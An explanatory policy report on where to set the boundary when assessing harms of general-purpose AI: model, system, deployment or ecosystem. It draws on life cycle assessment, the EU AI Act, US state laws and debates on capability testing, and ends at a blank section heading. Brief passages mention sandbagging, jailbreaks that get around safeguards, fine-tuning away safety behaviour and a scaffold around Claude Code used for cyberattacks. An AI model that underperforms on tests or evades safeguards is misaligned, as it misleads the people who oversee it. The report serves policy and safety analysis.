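# Where to draw the boundary when assessing harms of general-purpose AI models

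## What a harm assessment covers and how its boundary is set

A general-purpose AI model, often called a foundation model, is a computer program that is trained on a broad body of data and can be adapted to many tasks. The same model may summarise contracts for a law firm, write code for a bank and answer someone's question about a rash. A harm assessment examines what damage the model does or could do, to whom, and how badly. Regulators, companies, courts and researchers all make such assessments, and each must first decide what to examine: the trained model by itself, one particular use of it, the product that customers receive, or the whole chain of suppliers, firms and affected people. Some writers would rather examine the company that built the model. This choice strongly affects which harms an assessment can find. For example, if a hospital has switched off a model's warnings, testing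 the model in a laboratory will not reveal it. Studying the hospital could, but may not show that a thousand other customers rely on the same faulty model.

### From trained weights to a harmed person

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making of general-purpose AI into six stages. Developers and data workers first collect and clean the training data, and people label some of it by hand. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units. As it does so, an algorithm adjusts the weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the network, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. The developer now has a **model**,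 a large file containing the trained parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers) and the architecture needed to run them. The model does nothing until someone runs it.

The fourth stage produces a **system**, which is one or more models plus the interface, instructions, filters, tools and settings that let them act on an environment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system in which OpenAI combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The fifth stage is release to users, and monitoring and updating continue for as long as the system is in use. One company does not have to do all of this; for example, a firm can design a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's model.

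A **deployment** is a system in use in a particular setting, with particular users, purposes and oversight, so one system can have thousands of deployments. A **product** is what a company supplies to customers under its name, and what a court examines for defects. The **ecosystem** is all the suppliers, developers, deployers, users and affected people linked to a model, together with their combined effects. **Upstream** and **downstream** mean before and after a given point in the chain from suppliers to users. For example, data labelling is upstream of a model, and a customer's app is downstream.

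An invented case illustrates these terms. Firm A trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. Firm B builds a symptom-advice chatbot on A's model. B writes the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, connects a library of medical leaflets from which the chatbot retrieves passages, and adds a filter to block advice on drug doses. Insurer C offers the chatbot to its members. A member types that her chest feels tight. The chatbot says it may be indigestion and suggests rest, so she goes to bed when she should have gone to hospital. She survives with lasting damage to her heart.

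Hazard, harm and risk mean different things, though people often use the words interchangeably. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a hazard as any event or activity with the potential to cause harm, and a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. In this example, the hazard is the falsely reassuring reply, the harm is the damage to the patient's heart, and the risk combines how likely such damage is among C's members with how bad it would be. A laboratory test of A's model can reveal the hazard but cannot measure the risk, because the probability depends on how many members with urgent symptoms ask the chatbot, how many believe it, and whether C also gives them a nurse to ring.

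The definition of "systemic risk" can set the boundary of an assessment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term for risk that arises from how AI changes behaviour, organisations or social structures, rather than directly from what the technology can do. The European Union's AI Act uses it for a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. Someone assessing systemic risk from A's model would study patients, insurers and hospitals under the first definition, but would start with the model itself under the second.

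Each choice of object gives an assessor of the chatbot case a different view:

| Object examined | What the assessor sees | What the assessor misses |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | How often it gives false reassurance under test | B's instructions and leaflets; whether patients act on the answers |
| C's deployment | The members, the advice they get, any nurse on call | The same fault among other firms' users |
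| B's product | Design, warnings and defects in what B sells | Much of A's training; C's reasons for offering a chatbot at all |
| The ecosystem | Data workers, all three firms, patients, other apps on A's model, pressure on hospitals | A quick answer about which firm should have acted |
| A as a company | Its incentives, safety staffing and release decisions | What B and C did, and what happened to this patient |

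### Where the model ends and the system begins

The line between model and system now matters legally, because the AI Act puts some duties on providers of general-purpose models and others on providers of high-risk systems, without saying clearly what a model is. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) looked for a usable definition. They screened 896 academic papers, of which 37 met their criteria, and read more than 80 documents from governments, standards bodies and other organisations. They found 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms and 43 of "AI model", with some double counting. Many of the model definitions relied on the idea of a system.

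Most of the official wording comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, which had borrowed from a standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The OECD's 2019 text described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, something like a map that the rest of the system uses. By 2024 the OECD was describing the model as a core component that turns inputs into outputs, but it kept the older sense in the same document. Sun and colleagues trace much of today's confusion to this change. They also point out that the OECD expressly declined to deal with liability in its definition, and that European legislators then based legal obligations on that definition.

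Sun and colleagues define an AI model narrowly, as a set of trained parameters and their architecture, which is the exact specification of how those parameters turn an input into an output. They define an AI system as one or more models, an interface to an environment, and the configuration that connects these and any other parts. To decide whether an element belongs to the model, they ask whether it is a component of the system and whether it consists of trained parameters. They make one exception for architecture, which does not consist of trained parameters but counts because the parameters cannot produce anything without it.

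The test is easy to apply to most parts of the chatbot. A's weights are inside the model. B's system prompt (its standing instructions), leaflet library and temperature setting are outside it. The leaflet library is a retrieval database, which holds text that the software looks up while answering, and the temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. The patient's question is an input and belongs to neither the model nor the system. Sun and colleagues make the unusual choice of placing training data within the scope of the model, because it shaped the parameters. They place data looked up at run time within the scope of the system. On that reading, bad medical advice that A's model learned in training counts as an issue with the model, and an out-of-date leaflet counts as an issue with B's system.

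Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, makes the boundary harder to draw. Suppose B trains an adapter on transcripts of nurses' calls. An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a base model whose weights stay frozen; the best-known type is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Sun and colleagues count adapters as part of the model because they adjust its parameters and cannot work alone. On this view, the chatbot's model has two makers, and an assessor who tests only what A released has not tested the model that answered the patient.

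A filter that follows hand-written rules falls outside the model because it has no trained parameters. Sun and colleagues mark a filter that B trained on examples as "maybe", because it is unclear whether such a part is core to the system's work. Elsewhere in the same paper, they treat output filters and guardrails simply as system components. The question might be settled by another of their rules, which treats several trained parts as one model when they produce a single result together and could not produce it separately. A trained filter can usually classify text by itself, so under that rule it looks more like a second, smaller model inside the system, though Sun and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

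Companies do not consistently distinguish between models and systems either. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and moved to a "System Card" with GPT-4, and Anthropic made the same change with Claude 3.7. Sun and colleagues observe that Google DeepMind's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. A reader who compares these documents by their titles could be comparing a model alone with a model that has a safety filter.

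The proposal's makers acknowledge several gaps. They cannot say whether the tools an AI agent uses belong to the system, or how much change turns an old model into a new one. European Commission guidelines suggest that a modification may create a new model if it uses a third of the computing power of the original training. Yet a small amount of fine-tuning can remove a model's safety behaviour, so B could change the behaviour that matters most to patients while staying far below that threshold. The makers' academic search covered only English-language papers, and their operational definitions apply to little besides today's neural networks. Some researchers also reject the premise that a model always needs extra parts to become a system, although the recitals of the AI Act support it.

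Still, Sun and colleagues' reason for drawing the line is more persuasive than any particular placement of it. Model and system are worth separating when different firms build them and control different things. The definitions are meant to ensure that no duty is left unassigned when two companies are involved, and if the technology changed so much that the line no longer matched real differences in control, they would revise or drop it. Courts and data-protection authorities have already had to argue over where the line falls. For the chatbot, then, the useful question about any component is who could have changed it. A could have changed the weights and B the instructions, but only C could have decided to send a member who mentions her chest straight to a nurse.

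### How life cycle assessment sets a boundary

The field of life cycle assessment (LCA) has spent decades on the problem of where to stop counting. LCA is a standardised method for adding up a product's environmental burdens from raw material to disposal. Its two main standards, both from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), are ISO 14040, which gives the principles, and ISO 14044, which gives the detailed requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted both without changes, as *Environmental Management — Life Cycle Assessment — Principles and Framework* (2009) and *Environmental Management — Life Cycle Assessment — Requirements and Guidelines* (2009). The second edition of ISO 14040 dates from 2006, and ISO (2006) lists it as current after a review in 2022.

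An LCA has four phases. Take the example in ISO 14040, a comparison of paper towels with a hot-air hand dryer.

1. **Goal and scope.** The assessor states what the study is for, who will read it, what it will compare and where it will stop.
2. **Inventory.** For every process inside the boundary, from making paper to generating electricity, the assessor records what goes in and what comes out.
3. **Impact assessment.** The assessor converts those quantities into effects. Kilograms of different greenhouse gases, for instance, become a single figure for warming, in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent.
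4. **Interpretation.** The assessor checks whether the data are complete and whether the result would survive different assumptions, and only then draws conclusions.

The phases are iterative, so an unexpected finding in the inventory can lead the assessor to revise the scope. ISO 14040 states that there is no scientific basis for reducing the results to a single overall score, because any weighting of, say, warming against water pollution is a choice about values.

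Two decisions from the first phase matter most. One is the **functional unit**, the quantity of service to which the assessor scales every burden. To compare paper towels with hand dryers, for example, the assessor works out how much paper or hot air each method uses to dry the same number of pairs of hands. *Fundamentals of Life-Cycle Assessment* (2022), a guide from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States, lists a megajoule of fuel and a mile travelled by a vehicle as common units for transport fuels. The same fuels can rank differently under these two units if one engine goes further on the same energy.

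The right unit depends on who is asking. *Position* (Fernandez, Na and colleagues, 2026), a conference paper that argues for applying LCA to the resources AI consumes, suggests that a developer might count a set of trained models, while a customer might count a processed batch of queries. When assessing harm, the choice of unit can change which option looks safer. In a made-up example, C's members have 10,000 bouts of illness in a year. If they use the chatbot, they ask four questions per bout, and 20 of them delay urgent care. If they call a nurse, they make one call per bout, and 15 delay. Per thousand answers, the chatbot looks three times as safe, with 0.5 delays against the nurse's 1.5. Per thousand bouts, it is less safe, with 2 delays against 1.5. Bouts of illness are the better unit here because a patient wants a sound decision about her chest, regardless of how many messages it takes.

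The other decision is the **system boundary**, the line between the processes an assessment counts and those it ignores. A refinery burns fuel, but it also buys electricity, which someone generates from other fuels, and insurance from people who work in heated offices. Assessors cannot trace every input, so they have to stop somewhere, and ISO 14044 sets conditions for where they do. The boundary must fit the goal of the study. The assessor may leave out a stage or process only if the omission does not significantly change the overall conclusions, and must state each omission along with its reasons and implications. Loosely set boundaries have already confused the debate about AI's water use. Published estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and Fernandez and colleagues attribute part of the gap to whether researchers counted water used outside the data centre.

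This report uses several more terms from LCA. A cut-off rule lets an assessor leave out contributions too small to matter, judged by their mass, energy or environmental significance. Truncation error is the part of the true total that an assessment misses because its boundary is too narrow. Allocation divides a burden among the products or parties that jointly create it. An attributional assessment estimates the share of existing harm that belongs to the thing assessed, while a consequential assessment estimates how a decision would change total harm.

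Life cycle assessment (LCA) is a method for measuring pollution, so it has limits when applied to chatbots. ISO 14040 counts software as a product, but the standard typically leaves social and economic effects out of scope. It also separates LCA from risk assessment, because LCA measures everything relative to a functional unit and does not predict actual damage. LCA software could not calculate A, B and C for the patient's evening. A branch called social LCA does estimate social and economic impacts, but not the effects of a single wrong answer on a phone.

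The disputes are alike because a litre of fuel and a piece of medical advice both reach their user through a string of companies, each of which controls one part and can blame the others. The National Academies give four possible explanations for why LCAs of the same product contradict one another: the studies asked different questions, used different methods, drew on different data, or made different choices of scope and assumptions. Two assessors who disagree about A's model could differ in all four ways without noticing, since neither is required to write down where they drew the boundary. ISO 14044 requires LCA practitioners to do so. The nearest counterpart in AI is a proposal by Ze Shen Chin and Koen Holtman, endorsed by Sun and colleagues, that anyone who releases a new model should state in its documentation exactly what they consider the model's boundaries to be, before a dispute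 arises.

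## The case for assessing the model

Most laws aimed at the largest AI developers start from the trained model. The argument for doing so has five premises:

1. A model's dangerous abilities, such as guiding someone through making a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, come from its training.
2. Every application built on the model inherits those abilities.
3. Training such a model costs so much that only a few firms can do it, so regulators have few places to check.
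4. One good test of the model can serve thousands of applications.
5. Nobody can recall a model's weights after its developer has published them, so the test should come before release.

Training accounts for much of what a model can do. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, criticise an exclusive focus on the model but accept that much of the progress in language models came from putting more computation and data into training. Researchers describe this relationship with scaling laws, a simple version of which is error = k × C⁻ᵃ. Here, error is the model's error at predicting text, C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, and k and a are constants that researchers estimate from smaller models. If a is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the error by about 11%. The formula cannot be used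 to predict the point at which a model becomes able to help with a weapon, so someone has to test for that.

A product can inherit abilities that its users cannot normally reach. If A's model can write working malware, so can the model inside B's symptom chatbot, even if B's instructions and filters stop patients from getting any. But users sometimes find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around such safeguards. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, allowed for this. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order's definition of a dangerous model still applied when the developer had added safeguards.

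A largely practical argument for assessing the model is that testing every application instead would multiply the work. The European Commission expects its safety rules for the most advanced models to concern only a "small number of providers". Its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary rulebook that developers can use to show they comply with the AI Act, suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests of a serious risk. If a thousand firms each ran the same test on A's model, they would spend 20,000 business days learning roughly what A could have told them after 20.

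The point about recall is strongest for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. A developer that runs its model only on its own computers can quickly add a filter or withdraw the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can keep copies and train away the safety behaviour. Theft has the same effect, so developers who sign the Code must protect unreleased weights against attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. This duty ends when the developer makes the weights public.

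### How the law picks out a model

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to identify advanced AI models by the number of operations used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶. A common way to estimate the number of operations is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would have needed about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the EU threshold.

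Developers can measure computation precisely and estimate it before training begins, so they know early whether a law will apply to them. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that computation is a proxy for ability, which is a proxy for risk. Better training methods can produce the same ability with less computation, so a dangerous model could fall below a fixed threshold.

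California's legislators tried two opposite remedies in SB 1047, a bill vetoed by the governor in 2024. An early draft covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or likely to perform as well as a 2024 model of that size, so it would have included newer models that needed less computing. The final text covered only models that passed 10²⁶ operations and also cost more than $100 million to train, so it would have left out some large models as computing became cheaper. Like a cut-off rule in life cycle assessment, either version could leave out something that matters.

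The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold, and also designate a model below it after considering factors such as benchmark results and the number of users. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive. Some of these factors concern how people use the model, so the EU already considers a little more than the weights when it decides which models to designate.

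### What is in force in December 2026

The AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

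The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that the amendments left the duties for models unchanged but postponed the rules for many high-risk systems. The high-risk rules for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start in August 2028. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained full powers to investigate and penalise on 2 August 2026, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL. It can therefore already act against A if A's model is large enough. But if B's chatbot counts as a medical device, B will not be subject to the Act's high-risk rules until August 2028, although medical device law still applies.

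In the United States, the states have moved first. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the RAISE Act places its heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", who must publish a framework for managing risk and follow it.

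New York's legislature originally combined 10²⁶ operations with a training cost of $100 million. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reports that the amended act drops the cost test and copies California's two tiers, so that anyone who trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has some duties and large developers have more. The state opened a registration portal on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) puts the revenue threshold for large developers at $500 million a year. It also lists a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A similar Illinois law starts in 2027. These laws are not purely about models either, because they also depend on the developer's revenue. They may not last. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state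 laws* (2026) reported that two members of Congress published a draft bill in June 2026 that would override state AI laws for three years.

### What a capability test measures

A capability test estimates what a determined person could get a model to do. Testers may give the model exam questions, set it practical tasks such as finding a software flaw, or run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not.

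Under the European Commission's Code, the developer first writes scenarios of how serious harm could come about. Its testers then need access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They also try to draw out its full ability, a step called elicitation. They might give it more computing time, connect tools, fine-tune it or add a scaffold, which is software that breaks a task into steps and feeds the results back to the model. Their elicitation must at least match what the people in the scenario could do, and they must guard against sandbagging, in which a model underperforms because it has detected a test.

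Finally, the developer compares the results with risk tiers it set in advance, leaving a safety margin. The Code requires these tiers to be based on the model's capabilities and allows them to include risk estimates. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, add protections and assess it again.

An invented uplift study shows why ability ends up standing in for harm. A hundred novices attempt a harmless imitation of one step in making a pathogen, using A's model, and 30 succeed. Another hundred use only a search engine, and 10 succeed. The uplift is 20 percentage points. To estimate the harm, an assessor would need several other numbers:

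expected harm = people who try × chance of getting past the safeguards × uplift × chance that the remaining steps succeed × people hurt by a successful attack

The study measures only the uplift. Nobody has good figures for how many people would attempt an attack that has never happened, and if that guess is wrong by a factor of a hundred, so is the estimate of harm. But because the terms multiply, an uplift close to zero makes this kind of harm close to zero whatever the other numbers are. A well-run test that finds no dangerous ability is therefore good evidence about every application of the model. A test that does find one shows only that harm is possible if the other conditions hold.

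The method suits some harms far better than others. The Code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. All four tend to grow as models become more capable. The patient with the tight chest, by contrast, was hurt because A's model was not capable enough to recognise an emergency. The Code lists unreliability as a possible source of risk, and developers must consider other threats to public health. Still, A's model could pass all the tests for dangerous skill without anyone noticing the fault that harmed the patient.

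### Abilities that come from outside the model

Even for dangerous skills, a test before release may miss a good deal. Goemans and colleagues make this their main objection, arguing that people increasingly improve AI after its developer has finished training it. They call these improvements "non-model gains" and describe three kinds.

**Inference gains** come from using more computation each time the model runs. When researchers had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, write several answers and repeatedly combine them into better ones, it performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Laws that count training operations don't capture these gains. By the rule of thumb above, a model with four billion parameters would need more than 400 trillion training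 tokens to reach the EU's threshold, and computation that users use later does not count towards it. Goemans and colleagues worry that people with bad intentions will choose an open model and run it for longer, with no need to jailbreak a better-protected one.

**Systems gains** come from tools, elaborate instructions and scaffolds. Google's Big Sleep, which connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's makers. Outside groups have also built such systems. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to carry out cyberattacks. Scaffolds are cheap compared with training, and anyone can copy one once its design is known. Goemans and colleagues do not claim that most applications add dangerous capabilities, and a language-learning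 app or a customer-service agent usually adds none.

**Asset gains** come from things the developer lacks, such as classified data on pathogens, undisclosed software flaws or a government's private range for practising cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as a thousandfold increase in training computation, such as from 10²³ to 10²⁶ operations. They acknowledge that the effect of secret assets is very hard to estimate and that few organisations have such assets.

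Other changes may weaken model tests further. A model that controls a robot can cause physical harm. A model that keeps learning after release may lose its safety training. When millions of people rely on a few models, a small flaw can spread widely, or agents can cause failures in one another that no test of a single model would predict.

Goemans and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that the base model still limits what a system can do, since Big Sleep and other impressive scaffolds ran on models at or near the frontier. They reply that even if that limit stays where it is, cheaper and more widely available models keep improving, so more people can reach a dangerous level of capability. The second is that the alternatives to model-level rules are not ready. Rules for companies can turn into box-ticking, regulators would struggle to follow thousands of downstream firms, and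 monitoring customers' activity in the cloud conflicts with privacy law. They concede much of this but think it would be worse to start preparing only after model-level rules have failed.

They conclude that model-level governance should be "complemented rather than replaced". Developers should keep testing after release, watch public forums and leaderboards for new scaffolds, and try to forecast how much more others could get out of their models. A firm whose system is much more capable than the model inside it should run its own tests. They also want work on rules for companies, AI agents and cloud providers, and on society's ability to withstand attacks, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

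Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other firms took on more of the burden. That is a reason for some caution, although the public examples do not depend on who collected them. A bigger weakness is that the inference examples measure performance on benchmarks, and a small model that catches up on those may still be no use to someone making a weapon. The reply about cheaper models is convincing, however, and it affects the whole approach, because A's test result goes out of date even if its model does not change. The weights that A tested in 2025 may be unchanged in 2027, but the scaffolds around them will be better and computation will probably be cheaper.

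### Where the model boundary is already giving way

The European Commission's Code partly addresses this objection by requiring tests to include the tools, scaffolds and computing time that likely users would have. It also treats copies of a model with different tools or safeguards as versions of the same model. Sun and colleagues define a model narrowly, as only the trained parameters and their architecture. By that definition, the Code's testers are examining a small system. Some researchers go further and deny that safety is a property of a model at all.

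Developers' own documents have changed in a similar way. Sun and colleagues link OpenAI's and Anthropic's move from "model cards" to "system cards" to the growth of products that include more than a model. The broader documents better reflect what users encounter, but they can be less useful to a firm like B. If a system card reports that a chatbot blocked 99% of dangerous requests, B needs to know how many the model refused and how many a separate filter caught, because B may be buying the model without the filter. Sun and colleagues argue that bundling a model with other components should not change anyone's duties, and that a company selling such a package remains a model provider whatever it calls the package. The EU has also begun to treat models and systems together. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office alone has overseen systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according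 to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

The rules on accidents fit the model less well. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction "of an AI system" that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law (quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, but there is no separate definition for models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that these reports have no fixed deadline and are due only "without undue delay". The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on incident reports covers only high-risk systems.

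The gap often will not matter, because the definition covers incidents that lead to harm "directly or indirectly" and a faulty model usually does its damage through some system. It matters more when someone steals a model's weights, since no system has malfunctioned and nobody has yet been hurt. The European Commission's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights. They have two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. But the Code is voluntary, and where its terms conflict with the Act's definitions, the Act prevails. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act expressly requires authorities to respond to serious incidents involving high-risk systems, for instance with a recall, but leaves the response to the Commission's discretion when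 the incident involves a model.

The patient's heart damage would probably count as serious harm to health. If A has signed the Code and its model poses systemic risk, A has fifteen days to report the harm from when it learns that its model was involved. A may never learn this, because the insurer knows that she fell ill, B may have a log of the conversation, and A may have only a record that B's software sent some text to A's model that evening.

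## The case for assessing each deployment

A's record leaves out who asked the question, what worried her and what she did with the answer. People who want to assess each deployment believe that an answer's safety depends largely on facts like these. If they are right, better tests of A's model will not supply the missing information, because it is not in the model.

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument about misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends someone a link to a harmful web page or an infected attachment. The email might only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a file, as colleagues routinely do. The malicious part is the page or the file, which the model that writes the email has no access to. To be certain that its model never helped a phisher, a developer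 would have to stop the model from writing emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the same is true of biology. Most of what a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse bioengineering altogether. A propagandist, meanwhile, can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context later. Their argument runs roughly like this:

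1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the conversation.
2. Someone with bad intentions can keep those facts from the model.
3. So the model cannot reliably tell harmful requests from harmless ones.
4. So the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

They still see a use for red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But they want red teams to stop asking whether someone could misuse a model, since someone always could, and to ask instead what attackers can newly do, so that defenders can prepare. They would also rather have outsiders lead this work, because a developer that built the best possible hacking tool around its own model might have to admit that it was selling something it could not make safe.

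They allow a few exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them, and memorised copyrighted text is similar. They also listed intimate images made without consent at first, but withdrew that example after a reader pointed out that a model has no means of checking whether the person has consented. They still think it reasonable for a developer to make its model refuse to generate any nudity.

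The essay also excludes cases where people rely too much on bad medical or legal advice, and accepts that studying models makes sense in those cases. So it gives little reason to look beyond A's model to understand what happened to the patient. In her case, the argument for assessing the deployment has to come from safety engineering and from experiments with users.

### What the two sides disagree about

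The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its setting. He wrote that blanket statements excluding either are not helpful.

Stated this way, the two sides are close. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some measures in the model, and O'Keefe accepts that others belong elsewhere. They seem to disagree mainly about the step from 3 to 4, which assumes that a safeguard has little value unless the model can tell good requests from bad ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's own remark about nudity counts against this assumption, because refusing such requests may be worthwhile even though the model cannot tell which are good.

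Suppose a fraction p of requests of some kind are malicious. Each malicious request that the model answers causes an average harm h, and each harmless one is worth b to the person asking. Refusing every request of that kind is worthwhile if

p × h > (1 − p) × b

When a model has no information about a person's intentions, the benefit of refusing a request can be smaller or larger than the cost, as two examples with made-up numbers show. If one email request in 10,000 comes from a phisher and leads to $500 of damage, refusing them all prevents five cents of harm per request and costs perhaps $1 in convenience. If one question in a million about making a virus more contagious comes from someone who would use the answer, and the expected damage is $1 billion, refusing them all prevents $1,000 of harm per question and costs perhaps $50.

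The value of h should include only the marginal risk, meaning harm that the attacker could not have done with a search engine or another model. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger here. They argued in 2024 that information about pathogens was easy to find and that the laboratory work was the hard part. If so, refusing to give the information prevents little harm. Uplift studies can measure whether models now help with the laboratory work, and the answer may differ from one kind of misuse to another. That is closer to O'Keefe's position, although phishing still supports the original essay.

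Even the phishing example is now slightly out of date. In 2024, people mostly had models write text that they then used elsewhere. An AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords can see the context that was missing. An attacker can split the job between several accounts so that the plan isn't visible from any one of them, but this takes more effort. A company that hosts the model can also review hundreds of requests from one account, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than building the right judgement into the model.

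### Safety engineering before language models

Engineers were debating what safety is a property of long before chatbots existed. According to McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, safety engineering began around 1950 with space flight and some military equipment, and software specialists joined it in the 1980s. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies the work of Nancy Leveson, one of the pioneers, to AI (Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*). Leveson treats safety as a property of a whole system, meaning all the parts, including the people, working together in their environment, so a claim that software is safe means nothing without a description of the setting.

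Leveson often complains that people confuse safety with reliability. A component is reliable if it does what its makers intended, and engineers can test that on the component alone. Dobbe gives two examples of the difference. Face recognition can be accurate and still cause harm when someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying remains safe because crews get new measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

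The same could happen with the symptom chatbot. A's model might be right about chest pain 99 times in 100 and still be dangerous at an insurer whose members have nobody else to ask. A less accurate model could be safe at an insurer that sends any member who mentions her chest straight to a nurse.

Dobbe also borrows Leveson's "curse of flexibility". Physical materials limit what an engineer can build, but a programmer can always add another feature or patch, so the limit on software becomes what people can understand. The worst problems arise when nobody knows what the software should or should not do. Dobbe considers general-purpose models the extreme case of this curse.

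Dobbe was responding to the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, the predecessor of the 2026 edition. Its definition of a system left out the user, and it defined safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe objects that this boundary hides many remedies, such as training staff, changing a procedure or banning a use. Dobbe also criticises the phrase "unintended harm", arguing that developers can foresee the harm once they know how a model tends to malfunction, and that talk about what users intended can shift responsibility to people who have no way of spotting the fault.

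The brief concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron and that simpler, purpose-built models may be better where lives are at stake. This goes further than the argument supports. If safety depends on the whole arrangement, nobody can certify A's model as safe for every use. But an assessor may still be able to find it dangerous without knowing how it will be used, for instance if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The 2025 report was also broader than its glossary suggests. It warned that tests often miss hazards because test conditions differ from the real world, and it called for system safety methods, as Dobbe acknowledges.

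### Connecting model tests to particular uses

McDermid and colleagues try to join the testing of a model's general abilities, which they call "upstream safety", with the analysis of a particular use, which they call "downstream safety". They illustrate why the use matters with a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unexpectedly, so it needs limits on its force. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, who need to switch off its autonomy before they start work.

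One downstream method is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through a design with a list of guide words, asking how each kind of deviation could arise and what it would lead to. An invented study of the symptom chatbot might produce these entries:

- **Omission:** the chatbot does not ask whether the pain has spread to her arm.
- **Commission:** it reassures her before she has answered any questions.
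- **Too much:** it lists twelve possible causes and she cannot tell which ones matter.
- **Other than:** it gives her another country's emergency number.

The team would then look for causes and add protections. But to do this well, B and C need to know how A's model tends to fail. McDermid and colleagues suggest that upstream testers could give downstream teams "deviation classes" to interpret. These are general ways in which models depart from what people intended. One class is distributional shift, which happens when a system operates in conditions unlike those in its training. If a self-driving car moves from France to Germany, the downstream team would ask whether the road signs differ enough to cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

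They would put the results into a modular safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use. For the chatbot, A could supply the module about the model, while B and C supplied those about the system and the members who use it. This would at least make clear who had to provide which evidence.

McDermid and colleagues call the deviation classes speculative. They also acknowledge that engineers do most of this analysis by hand, which is intractable given the number of applications and how fast they change, so it would need to be automated. They are doubtful about using one AI to check another, because two models trained on the same data may fail in the same way at the same time.

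### The same answer for different people

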